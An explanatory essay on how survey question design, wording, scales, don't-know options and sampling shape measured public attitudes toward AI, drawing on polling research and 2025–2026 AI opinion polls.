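# Closed-ended polls, open-ended answers and deliberation as measures of attitudes toward AI

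## What a survey answer about AI measures

In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national telephone poll from March, 80% of American adults said they were very or somewhat concerned about artificial intelligence. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, where people name the country's main problem in their own words, 1% or fewer have named computers or technology in each month since April 2026.

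Both numbers can be accurate because the pollsters asked different kinds of questions. Quinnipiac used a closed-ended question, in which respondents choose from a list of answers. Gallup used an open-ended question, in which they answer without a list. Haaland, Roth and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding Economic Behavior Using Open-Ended Survey Data* that open-ended questions do not steer people toward any listed answer. The responses therefore reflect what is already on people's minds, which makes them a measure of salience, or how readily an issue comes to mind without a prompt. A person can feel strongly about AI when asked about it but never bring it up themselves.

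The 80% is a topline, the headline percentage for the whole sample. Some of the answers behind it may be non-attitudes, which come from people who had no opinion on the matter until the interviewer asked. Other respondents may have given a hasty view, and their considered opinion, the one they would hold after receiving information, hearing opposing arguments and having time to think, could be different. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how much of a typical topline consists of each, and the answer depends on what people do in the few seconds between hearing a question and answering it.

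### Stored opinions and coin flips

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) describe the standard view that people already hold opinions before the interview and the survey passively records them. If so, the same people should mostly give the same answers if interviewed again, unless something has changed their minds.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published evidence that many survey answers do not reflect settled opinions. He used a panel survey that interviewed the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 65% of them took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the dispute, explains why Converse doubted that the others had changed their minds. The national totals hardly moved, so changes in one direction would have had to be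 offset by almost as many in the other. Answers four years apart also matched about as well as answers two years apart, whereas real changes of mind should accumulate over time.

Converse proposed instead that some people have a fixed opinion and always report it, while the rest pick a side at random each time. If a share *s* has a fixed opinion on a two-sided question, the share giving the same answer twice is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. Setting that equal to thirteen in twenty (65%) gives *s* = 0.3. Roughly 70% of respondents are then guessing, and more than half of those who look consistent (35 of every 65) got there by luck. If this is right, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews was guessing, so their third answer should be unrelated to their second. On one question, about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power, the data fitted this prediction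 almost perfectly, and Converse's reading implied that up to 80% of people had no real position. Other questions fitted less well, and Converse allowed for a small group who had really changed their minds.

Smith's main criticism is that Converse never settled how little opinion an answer must reflect to count as a non-attitude. Some people understand the question and form an honest opinion on the spot, which puts them between those who have no idea what it refers to and those who have a firm view. Smith concluded that attitudes and non-attitudes lie on a continuum.

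### The case against the questions

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed Converse's panel and attributed the inconsistency in respondents' answers over time to the questions. A respondent with a steady position still has to fit it to loosely worded options, and may choose a different one on another day. When Achen estimated the effect of this vagueness and corrected for it, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared.

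A simplified version of the arithmetic shows how that can happen. Let ρ be a question's reliability, the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. Let *s*₁₂ and *s*₂₃ be the true stability of their positions from the first interview to the second and from the second to the third. The correlations between answers are then

*r*₁₂ = ρ*s*₁₂, *r*₂₃ = ρ*s*₂₃, *r*₁₃ = ρ*s*₁₂*s*₂₃,

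which gives ρ = *r*₁₂*r*₂₃/*r*₁₃. Suppose all three correlations are 0.4, a value typical of Converse's data. Reliability comes out at 0.4 and true stability at exactly 1. So the flat pattern over time that led Converse to infer guessing also fits a public whose opinions never moved, answering questions that are mostly noise.

Achen also supported this view with evidence that the noise differed little between kinds of respondent, and Converse admitted in his own notes that the questions needed rewriting before congressmen could answer them comfortably. But the correction assumes that answers vary around a steady attitude, which is the point in dispute. Smith objects that, under this assumption, any amount of variation counts as confirmation. Zaller and Feldman add that this "error" makes up half or more of the variation in answers to typical questions, and that nobody had explained what it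 consists of.

Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, found a better way to separate the two explanations. If vague wording causes the instability, it should affect everyone about equally. They took an American panel from 1972 to 1976, averaged answers to four economic questions to reduce the noise, and sorted people by whether they knew where the presidential candidates stood on those questions. Scores four years apart correlated at 0.88 among respondents who placed the candidates correctly on all four, but at 0.36 among those who got all four wrong. Achen was partly right, since averaging four questions instead of relying on one raised the overall correlation from 0.43 to 0.61. But much of the instability is in the opinions themselves. Freeder and colleagues estimate that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy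 issues. They leave open whether knowing the party line steadies people's views or whether people with steady views are the ones who learn it.

### Answers built on the spot

Zaller and Feldman argued that most people hold a mix of considerations, meaning reasons for favouring one side or the other, and that on most issues these conflict. They rejected Converse and Achen's shared premise that a person has either one opinion on an issue or none. In their account, people answer a question by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment. Which ones come to mind depends partly on chance, and people are more likely to draw on anything they have thought about recently, including the previous question. Zaller's fuller version, the receive-accept-sample model, also explains where the considerations come from. People receive messages from politicians and the media, accept those that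 suit their existing outlook, and sample from what they have accumulated when they answer a survey question.

One respondent in their data, a teacher, emphatically wanted more government spending in May 1987, saying the country faced a crisis in education. A month later the same teacher wanted spending cut, saying government was too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher gave strongly felt reasons both times, which fits neither Converse's explanation of such changes as non-attitudes nor Achen's explanation of them as measurement error.

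The teacher took part in a study designed to detect such shifts. Interviewers questioned 457 people in May and 360 of them again in June, asking some to say what came to mind before they answered a closed question and others to say it afterwards. Of those who commented first, roughly 75% expressed some conflict or ambivalence on each issue. The balance of people's remarks correlated with their answers, at about 0.4 for remarks made beforehand and 0.7 for remarks made afterwards. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of that gap to errors in recording the closed answers, but it could also arise if people adjust their reasons to match the answer they have just given, a habit that Haaland and colleagues warn about.

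Zaller later acknowledged that his model best explains attitudes that follow political leaders, and that it leaves out ones that are harder to shape, such as those of people who follow a single issue closely. For the ordinary respondent, though, it is the most convincing of the three accounts, because it explains both why answers change between interviews and why they depend on the questionnaire. Pure guessing would pull answers to a two-sided question toward an even split, so a result of 80% concern about AI cannot come mostly from guessing. On Zaller's model, it could well come from a sample of people's thoughts that leans toward worries because the question has just asked about worry.

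### What the margin of error leaves out

Sampling error arises because a poll reaches only some people. Measurement error is the gap between a person's answer and what the pollster wanted to learn. A poll's published margin of error describes only sampling error.

For a random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a certain answer, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people and *p* at 50%, that is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000) = 1.96 × 0.0158, or 3.1 percentage points. If a pollster drew many such samples and asked each the same question, about 95% of the results would fall within about three points of the result from asking the whole population. Weighting the sample widens the margin. For example, Quinnipiac reported 3.3 points for 1,397 people, while the formula alone gives 2.6.

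The wording stays the same throughout that imaginary exercise, so the formula doesn't account for how a different wording would have changed the answers. Interviewing more people doesn't remove the effect of wording either. If a loaded phrase shifts answers by 10 points, the typical total error for 1,000 people is √(1.6² + 10²), or 10.1 points, where 1.6 is the sampling error and 10 is the bias. With 10,000 people, it is 10.0 points. Gallup (2026) warns alongside its July results that question wording can introduce error or bias beyond sampling error.

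The formula also assumes a random sample, which is uncommon in research on AI. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (*What Does the Public Think About AI?*, 2025) examined recruitment in 112 studies for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Only 18% used probability samples, in which everyone has a known chance of selection, and 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (*Surveys Considered Harmful?*, 2024) reviewed 44 papers and found that 14 claimed a representative sample but did not use the term consistently.

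### Why AI is a hard case

Surveys have used the word "AI" to cover chatbots, self-driving cars, facial recognition and software that makes decisions about people. Two respondents who both choose "somewhat concerned" may be thinking of different technologies. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, an analysis based on AI-assisted interviews, attributes contradictory headline results from major pollsters to this ambiguity.

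AI products also change between surveys. A pollster who repeats a 2021 question in 2026 is in effect asking about different products, so a rise in concern could mean that people have changed their minds about the same products or that they are applying the same attitudes to new ones. Asking identical questions regularly over a long period would at least show when answers changed. In January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no such tracker for the United States, although Germany had a detailed monthly one from 2020 to 2024.

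Answers about AI policies may also be unstable because the policies are unfamiliar. In the research that Smith reviewed, people gave steadier answers to questions that were concrete and close to everyday life. Asking whether AI will take one's job fits that description, unlike asking whether developers should need a licence to train very large models. In the panels that Freeder and colleagues studied, people who knew where the parties stood tended to have more stable views, so answers about a licensing scheme are probably less stable among people who don't know what their party thinks of it. Yet Dreksler and colleagues found that many surveys assume respondents are familiar with AI without checking.

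### Three standards for a measure

A good measure of opinion should give similar results when pollsters ask the same people again, match what those people do, and stay stable when the question changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Polls about AI rarely come with evidence on any of these criteria.

Asking people the same question again is informative only if the analysis allows for real changes in attitude. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year and found that positive and negative attitudes toward AI both declined on average, while people's own ratings of their dependence on it rose. The sample is small, and the averages don't show how consistent each person was. Still, these people had more experience of AI by the end, so it would be odd to treat the decline as a defect of the questionnaire. Inconsistency over a few weeks, as with the teacher,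 is stronger evidence that answers are unreliable. Zaller and Feldman note that two interviews can't distinguish random fluctuation from true change, so a proper test needs at least three. Even perfect consistency proves little by itself, because people who agree with every statement will also answer consistently.

Behaviour offers a check from outside the survey, but it matches attitudes only loosely. Dreksler and colleagues caution that people who support some use of AI may not intend to use it themselves, and that opposition poorly predicts political action. Some people also use AI without usually trusting it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% had used AI to research a topic, while 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. Those answers need not conflict, since people can use a tool and double-check it. According to work that Haaland and colleagues cite, people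 predict their own behaviour quite well in familiar, everyday situations. Few people have ever had to vote on AI regulation, so there is much less basis for trusting their predictions of how they would vote.

To test whether irrelevant changes to a question affect the answers, pollsters need a split-ballot experiment, which gives different versions to random parts of the sample. In a Cold War example that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans would let communist reporters work in the United States, compared with 73% of those who had first been asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. Such order effects occur among well-informed people as well as uninformed ones. But the earlier question also reminded respondents of fairness between countries, which many of them would consider a good reason, so the 73% may be closer to their considered opinion. Similarly, when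 a question about job losses comes just before one about regulating AI, a pollster has to decide whether it distorts the answer or raises something the respondent would have wanted to consider.

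## How the wording of a closed question changes the result

A pollster can keep the topic of a closed-ended question about AI but name a different object, ask for a feeling instead of a forecast, offer other alternatives, use another scale or move the question to a different point in the questionnaire. These changes often shift the result by much more than a typical margin of error of three or four points.

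### The object

In March 2026, 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI was likely to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Workers were as pessimistic as everyone else about jobs in general (71% of white-collar and 73% of blue-collar workers expected a decrease), so the gap comes mostly from asking about people's own jobs rather than all jobs, and perhaps partly from asking about concern rather than expectation. The same respondents opposed the military using AI to select targets by 51% to 36% but split 45% to 44% on using it for surveillance, a difference that a single question about "military AI" would have hidden.

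Some pollsters define AI before they ask about it, and their definitions differ. The Pew Research Center (2025) says AI learns human tasks, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures". Quinnipiac's definition includes "creating text, images, and making decisions". Someone who has just heard about AI making decisions may well give a more worried answer than someone who has just read about speech recognition, but only an experiment could show whether this happens.

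Naming a policy's sponsor also changes what a question measures. In December, Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, told Democrats that a bill to stop states regulating AI was "primarily being proposed by Donald Trump and some Republicans in Congress", then asked whether Democratic leaders should support it. The cue is realistic, since voters usually learn who is behind a bill. But the answers can't be used to separate Democrats' views of the policy from their views of Trump.

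### Worry, forecasts and support

In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a poll from about four months earlier in which 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The two results are compatible, because people can be concerned about an outcome without thinking it likely. Quinnipiac also asked about a weaker claim, since its question included both "could" and "potentially" and a threat to survival is less than extinction.

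Support for a policy is also different from concern about human survival. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% backed independent safety standards for AI companies, so at least 13% of the sample must have wanted such standards without having that concern.

Journalists sometimes change a poll's verb when they report the results. On 16 September 2026, Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* and The Express Tribune published *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, apparently about the same poll. People can judge that a risk exists without feeling afraid of it, and the Tribune's own summary calls the risk "moderate".

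Swapping one adjective for a near-synonym may change a poll's result. In June 2026, 52% of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited. In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 40% were more anxious than hopeful and 27% more hopeful. The negative answer led by 43 points in Pew's poll and 13 in Navigator's. The samples differ, and opinion could have changed over the summer, although a sudden improvement in mood is unlikely because Navigator found demand for regulation rising during 2026. The adjectives are a better explanation, since a person can be hopeful about AI, say for medicine, without feeling anything as strong as excitement.

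### The alternatives

*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters in June, gives the clearest example of how the alternative offered can change the result. Two questions described a ban on local data centres in identical words but paired it with different alternatives. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban, compared with 38% when the data centre's AI systems had to follow safety and transparency rules. Neither figure measures support for a ban on its own, because both questions asked people to choose between the ban and a specific alternative.

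The wording of the middle option also affects the result. Pew lets people say they are "equally concerned and excited", and 37% did so in June 2026. The AI Policy Institute asked a similar question that month with "totally neutral" in the middle, and 19% chose it. Someone with strong feelings in both directions fits Pew's middle option but not the institute's. Pew's 37% probably also includes people with no strong feelings.

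Quinnipiac avoided this in March by asking about excitement and concern separately. It found 35% excited and 80% concerned, which adds up to 115%, so at least 15% were both. This is also why Quinnipiac's 80% doesn't contradict Pew's 52%. Many of Pew's "equally" group have some concern, and some of those who are more excited may too.

A checklist gives even lower numbers. YouGov's *AI* (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens, starting about a week after Quinnipiac finished its March interviews. Respondents could tick any number of words to describe how they felt about advances in AI. Only 47% ticked "concerned", while 54% ticked "cautious" and 38% "skeptical". Someone who has ticked "cautious" may see no need to tick "concerned" as well, and nobody has to consider every word on the list, whereas Quinnipiac's interviewers made each person give an answer about concern.

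### The scale

A poll's headline figure often combines several answers. Quinnipiac's 80% combines the 38% who were very concerned with the 42% who were somewhat concerned, on a question with four possible answers. The Pew Research Center (2024) offered five answers when it asked about specific worries about AI: extremely, very, somewhat, not too and not at all concerned. "Somewhat" is the middle answer on that scale, so a figure that combines the top two answers leaves it out. Mild unease can therefore count as concern in one poll but not in the other.

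Most of the difference between polls also comes from the mild category. In March, 38% of respondents were very concerned about AI and 42% were somewhat concerned. In September, 38% were very concerned about AI's threat to human survival and 35% were somewhat concerned. The total fell from 80% to 73% entirely because a smaller share chose "somewhat concerned". The strongest category is often more informative for comparing polls.

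### The place in the questionnaire

Earlier questions can affect later answers by bringing considerations to mind, as the Cold War example about reporters showed. Pew limits this by asking about concern and excitement second, after defining AI and asking how much people have heard about it. It also rotates the first two answers so that neither always comes first. Quinnipiac asked about excitement immediately before concern, which may have prompted some people to balance one answer against the other.

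A more worrying case is an October poll of 2,000 adults (Demand Progress, 2025), in which 63% said yes when asked whether AI could soon be used dangerously, with biological and nuclear weapons and the blackmail of users given as examples. The next question listed in the results is whether AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, and 76% said yes. If respondents saw the questions in that order, they answered the second with weapons and blackmail fresh in their minds.

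### Why people agree with statements

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of what it says. Some people agree out of politeness, and others because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an objection. An agree/disagree question counts all of them as supporters of the statement. A balanced question presents two positions instead of one statement to agree with, so the same people have to choose on some other basis.

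If a share *a* of people agree with any statement, and a share *p* of everyone else hold the view in the statement, the pollster records *a* + (1 − *a*)*p* in agreement. With *a* at 20% and *p* at 60%, that is 68%. If the pollster gives the opposite statement to another random group, agreement there is 20% + 80% × 40%, or 52%. The two results add up to 120%, and the excess over 100% is *a*.

Another reason a balanced question usually lowers support is that the other position reminds people of an argument they might not have thought of. On Zaller and Feldman's account of survey answers, this changes the mix of considerations people draw on. Pew asked a balanced question in 2024 about whether people were more concerned that the government would "go too far" or "not go far enough" in regulating AI. A yes/no question such as Demand Progress's presents only one side. A balanced version might ask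 whether companies should have to prove a system is safe before releasing it, or should be free to release it and pay for any harm.

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, between 82% and 86% of respondents agreed with three statements about keeping AI under human control, including one that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. On five questions that made them choose between stricter and lighter oversight, between 62% and 78% chose the stricter option. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, could explain the gap, but so could the fact that the statements and the choices concern different policies. Because agreeing with any of the three statements meant favouring control, there is no way to tell how much of the agreement was acquiescence.

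Offering an alternative doesn't always reduce support. When the institute asked people whether they supported or opposed a formal review before release, 65% were in favour. When it asked them to choose between a "light touch" and such a review, which it compared to the approval of new drugs, 68% chose the review. An unpopular alternative can raise support, and the institute's highest figure for oversight, 78%, came from a question in which the alternative was no regulation at all.

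### Ipsos and Pew in 2025

All of these effects bear on two American results that seem to contradict each other. Ipsos (2025), an international polling company, found Americans evenly divided on whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. The Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults and found that five times as many were more concerned than excited about AI as were more excited than concerned.

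| | Ipsos | Pew Research Center |
|---|---|---|
| Object | "Products and services using artificial intelligence" | "The increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" |
| Kind of answer | A judgement of benefits and drawbacks | A feeling |
| Form | Agree or disagree with one statement | A choice of three options, the first two in rotating order |
| Middle option | None in the published results | "Equally concerned and excited", always last |
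| No opinion | About 17% neither agreed nor disagreed | No "don't know" online; 1% gave no answer |
| Sample | About 1,000 online adults aged 18 to 74 | 5,023 adults, mostly online, some by telephone |
| Dates | 21 March to 4 April | 9 to 15 June |
| Result | 42% agree, 41% disagree | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited, 38% equally |

The Ipsos survey itself has the most useful evidence on which differences matter. Ipsos also asked the same people about their feelings, and 64% agreed that AI products made them nervous, while only 38% agreed that the products made them excited. People can think a product does more good than harm and still be nervous about it. Ipsos too found more worry when it asked about feelings, so the two pollsters disagree much less than they seem to from their best-known numbers.

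Pew's middle option explains much of the remaining difference. The ratio of five to one leaves out the 38% who chose "equally". If Pew had removed that option and those people had divided evenly, the result would have been 69% to 29%, not far from the 64% and 38% that Ipsos found.

YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August survey of 1,128 adults, asked respondents to weigh the benefits of AI "for society" against its drawbacks on a balanced scale. Of those surveyed, 25% thought the benefits greater, 36% thought the drawbacks greater, 20% thought the two about equal and 19% didn't know. Unlike Ipsos's question, YouGov's named society and offered a balanced choice. Either change could have lowered the favourable share from Ipsos's 42% to 25%, and the two polls can't show which had the larger effect.

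*What Do People Really Think About AI?* reports an October 2025 survey of 500 adults in which 50% agreed with the same Ipsos statement and 20% disagreed. Disagreement was only half what Ipsos had found, a gap far too large for sampling error, although the article calls the result familiar. Identical wording can therefore produce different results when the sample, the date and perhaps the answer options differ. Follow-up interviews suggest that answers also depend on whether people are thinking of their own use of AI or of its effects on society.

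### Isolating the effect of wording

The two groups in a split-ballot experiment differ only by luck in age, politics and everything else, so a gap larger than luck would produce must come from the wording. For shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ in groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the standard error of the difference is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂).

Suppose two groups of 500 people see different wordings of a question about a policy, and 60% of one group and 50% of the other support it. The standard error of the 10-point difference is √(0.24/500 + 0.25/500), or 0.031, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 6 points. The wording effect is probably real, but it could be as small as 4 points or as large as 16. Reducing the margin to 4 points would take about 1,200 people in each group.

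The AI Policy Institute's two data-centre questions come close to such an experiment. If random halves of the sample had each answered one, the 19-point gap would have a margin of error of about 6 points, or about 8 after allowing for the way the institute weights its sample, so wording would clearly be responsible. If the same voters answered both questions, the margin would be smaller, but some people might have softened their second answer after giving the first. The institute also found that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions, but this is weaker evidence about wording. The questions name different policies, from national-security testing to mandatory safety standards, and people may like some more than others.

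Pew's 2025 questionnaire included an experiment on question order. Pew asked a random part of the sample to rate the benefits of AI before its risks, gave everyone else the reverse order, and recorded which order each person saw. With around 2,500 people in each group, a comparison would have a margin of error of just under 3 points. Pew also randomly divides its sample between two forms of the questionnaire, but mostly to cover more topics. For instance, one form has a question about AI in weather forecasting, and the other has one about AI in choosing juries.

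### An experiment on human-like language

Many critics object to describing AI with human terms such as "thinks" or "hallucinates" because these words may lead people to overestimate what the systems can do. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language changes opinions. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept the 815 who passed a reading test.

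Hou and colleagues asked participants questions about AI before and after they read seven or eight pages of articles. The articles covered either large language models or the recommendation systems behind services such as YouTube, and the researchers randomly assigned each participant a version with human-like descriptions of AI or a plain version. Where the human-like text says that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", the plain text refers to "the mechanisms behind them". To estimate the effect of the human-like wording, the researchers subtracted the average change in answers among readers of the plain text from the average change among readers of the human-like text.

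The 13 measures included who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it and whether its overall effect on society is good. For each measure, the researchers calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data would be if the wording had an effect with how probable they would be if it had none. With both technologies combined, 12 measures favoured no effect, and the one on how good AI teachers will be was inconclusive. For language models alone, only seven favoured no effect, five were inconclusive, and the one on teachers gave weak evidence of an effect.

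A fifth group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, to check that reading could change opinions at all. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively (with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real change) and had less confidence in safety testing (about 37). Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not its size. These readers had no comparison group, and some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. The result on losing control of AI was still inconclusive, even though the articles were about severe risks.

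Several pages of text describing AI in human terms had little effect in the study, so a few such words in a poll question are unlikely to have a large effect, though a small one is still possible. With groups of this size (366 and 352), the difference between them on a simple yes/no question would have a margin of error of about 7 points. The study's test was more sensitive than that because it compared each person's answers before and after reading. A text's claims about AI seem to matter more than whether it describes the system as thinking.

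### Comparing the polls of autumn 2026

Quinnipiac, Navigator and the AP-NORC Center published widely quoted results on AI within a month of each other. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the results from the AP-NORC Center, which is run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

| Poll | Question | Result | Sample and mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, 30 September | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% concerned, 25% not | National sample of adults; live telephone interviews, sometimes with web surveys by text message |
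| Quinnipiac University, 30 September | Independent safety standards for AI companies, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose | As above |
| AP-NORC, as told by Labow, 24 to 28 September | Whether AI in the US is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly, a quarter about right | 2,140 adults from a random-sample panel; online and telephone |
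| Navigator Research, October | More or less regulation of AI | 66% more, 12% less | National survey |

Quinnipiac and Navigator asked different questions, so the 20-point gap between support for safety standards and support for more regulation doesn't mean that a fifth of Americans want standards but oppose regulation. Quinnipiac described a specific measure and named a drawback, while Navigator asked about "regulation" in general, a word that some people dislike whatever it refers to.

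AP-NORC's 64% is close to the 63% who chose "too quickly" in February in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose, and found fewer people than AP-NORC who thought the pace was about right (19%) or too slow (2%). The agreement on "too quickly" despite that difference is a good sign that the figure is reliable. Another poll, reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), found that 71% held this view in May.

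Questions about what companies should do give a different number. In September, 30% told Quinnipiac that American companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% said they should slow down. Reporting only the combined 77% would hide the fact that most of these people don't want companies to stop, which is the point CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) made in its headline. Quinnipiac also found earlier that AI was moving faster than 51% of people had expected, but that result doesn't belong in either comparison because people can be surprised by the pace and still be pleased with it.

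Even similar questions about regulation gave results 9 points apart. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, in a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 74% thought it was not doing enough. The interviews overlapped, so a change in opinion can't explain the gap, which is about twice the combined margin of error. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports that the figure for "too little" was 76% by October, in a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people. The apparent rise since the spring is 11 points if measured from Annenberg's result but only 2 points if measured from Quinnipiac's.

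Trends are more reliable when one pollster repeats its own question. Navigator's 66% was six points higher than its result from December 2025. The share of people who told Pew they were more concerned than excited rose from 50% in June 2025 to 52% a year later, but that change could be chance, because the two polls' margins of error, 1.6 and 1.8 points, combine to 2.4 points.

### Who pays for the polls

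Quinnipiac University funds its own polls, and the Associated Press and NORC pay for theirs, according to AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026). Navigator is a progressive project that also publishes advice on political messaging. The AI Policy Institute, Demand Progress and the Future of Life Institute all favour stricter rules for AI. The Future of Life Institute published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults.

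Advocacy groups that sponsor polls don't necessarily get higher numbers. Quinnipiac found 86% support for safety standards, while the AI Policy Institute found that 78% preferred mandatory standards to no regulation, and Demand Progress found that 76% wanted proof of safety before release. Sponsors influence results more through which questions they ask and how they combine the answers. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters who should regulate AI, 20% would let states make their own rules indefinitely, 50% would let them do so until Congress passes a federal law, and 16% would bar them from regulating it. The institute combines the first two groups to report that 70% want states to keep some authority. A group campaigning for a single national law could combine the last two to report that 66% want states to give way to Congress, either now or once it acts.

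## Don't-know answers and opinions formed on the spot

The Pew and AP-NORC polls on the pace of AI found that almost the same share of people said "too quickly", but 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, while the answers Labow reports for AP-NORC cover all but about 3% of people. If both pollsters had dropped everyone without an answer, the shares would have been 75% for Pew and 66% for AP-NORC, and the results would have seemed inconsistent.

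### Ways of recording no opinion

Many polls offer only "support" and "oppose". Online respondents can often leave such a question blank, but very few do. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested a "don't know" option with 4,810 Americans from Prolific's online panel, who answered eight questions about policies such as the minimum wage, abortion and the estate tax. A random half saw the option below "support" and "oppose". They chose it or skipped the question 15% of the time, while the other half skipped 10 times in 19,240. Average support for the policies was 67.3% without the option and 58.8% with it.

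Telephone interviewers often don't mention "don't know" but record it when someone volunteers it. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152 August 2024 Final Questionnaire* (2024) uses this approach for some questions and offers "not sure" as an answer for others. On a question about how much people worried about AI being used to impersonate others, interviewers had a "don't know" code that they were told not to read out, and web respondents who didn't know could only leave the question blank. On whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs, web respondents saw "Not sure" below the other answers, and interviewers read out "Or are you not sure?" Pew mostly offered "not sure" on questions about forecasts and judgements, and left it out on questions about feelings and experiences.

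According to Smith, the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found in split-ballot experiments that explicitly offering "don't know" as an answer typically raised its share by 20 to 25 percentage points. In the 1978 General Social Survey, a long-running American study, 4.7% of respondents said they didn't know where they stood on a scale from liberal to conservative when the question left that option out, compared with 22.4% when it was included. People may also find it more embarrassing to tell an interviewer they don't know than to click a box. It is therefore risky to compare don't-know rates from a telephone poll and a web poll unless both offered the option or both left it out.

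A filter question asks people whether they have a view before asking what it is. The National Election Study, an American academic survey, asked people whether they had been "concerned enough" in the question of whether the federal government should ensure that black and white children went to the same schools "to favor one side or the other". *The Two Faces of Public Opinion* (Berinsky, 1999) reports that 35.3% gave no opinion in 1992. Strong filters can put off people who do have a view. The experiments in *'No Opinion'-Filters* (1989) found that the stronger the filter's wording, the more respondents expected difficult questions to follow. Asking whether people have "thought carefully" about licensing AI developers might therefore exclude some who have a simple but genuine opinion.

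A neutral midpoint can hide don't-knows. People can truthfully say that they "neither agree nor disagree" with a statement whether they have never thought about it or have weighed it up and come out in the middle. *Middle alternatives revisited* describes a test of this with 3,113 people in Britain in 2008. Interviewers asked random groups about genetically modified food, nanotechnology or the European Commission, and only 41% to 58% took a side. Those who chose the midpoint were then asked whether they had no opinion or one "right in the middle". The paper concludes that the midpoint works as a way of saying "I don't know". Some of the 19% who told the AI Policy Institute in June 2026 that they felt "totally neutral" about AI may also have had no opinion.

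Pollsters can also follow up by asking how much people care. A month before the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, Gallup found 29% in favour of war and 30% against, while 41% would not have been upset whichever way the decision went, according to iMediaEthics. A similar follow-up on AI regulation would separate people who want it from those who merely don't mind it.

### Opinions about laws that do not exist

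Around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people in the area whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975 should be repealed. The law did not exist, but 33% took a side. Bishop called these answers "pseudo-opinions", according to the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019). Most people, however, resisted the pressure to have an opinion.

Schuman and Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure bills, and between 26% and 31% offered opinions on them. One was the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. Many who answered seem to have assumed from its name that it would curb inflation, which they wanted. Smith's review found that this kind of inference explains many opinions on invented or obscure topics, and that few people confuse the topic with a real one they know. Other respondents apparently picked an answer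 to avoid admitting ignorance.

Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) ran a split-ballot experiment with three invented issues and then repeated it. In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, they concluded that people give opinions on such issues largely because of how interviewers ask the questions and handle "don't know" answers. An interviewer who accepts the first "don't know" will record fewer of these opinions than one who presses for a choice.

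Jones's *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* reports that YouGov later repeated the Public Affairs Act question in Britain, where 9% wanted to repeal the law and 9% wanted to keep it. Other versions of the question suggest that people were not just guessing, despite the even split. Without any cue, Labour voters divided 12% to 11% on repeal. They opposed it by 24% to 10% when told that some Conservative politicians wanted it, and supported it by 19% to 4% when told that some Labour politicians did. The groups are small, but the swings are large and in the expected directions. In a similar American poll, 39% of Republicans opposed repeal after reading that Barack Obama favoured it.

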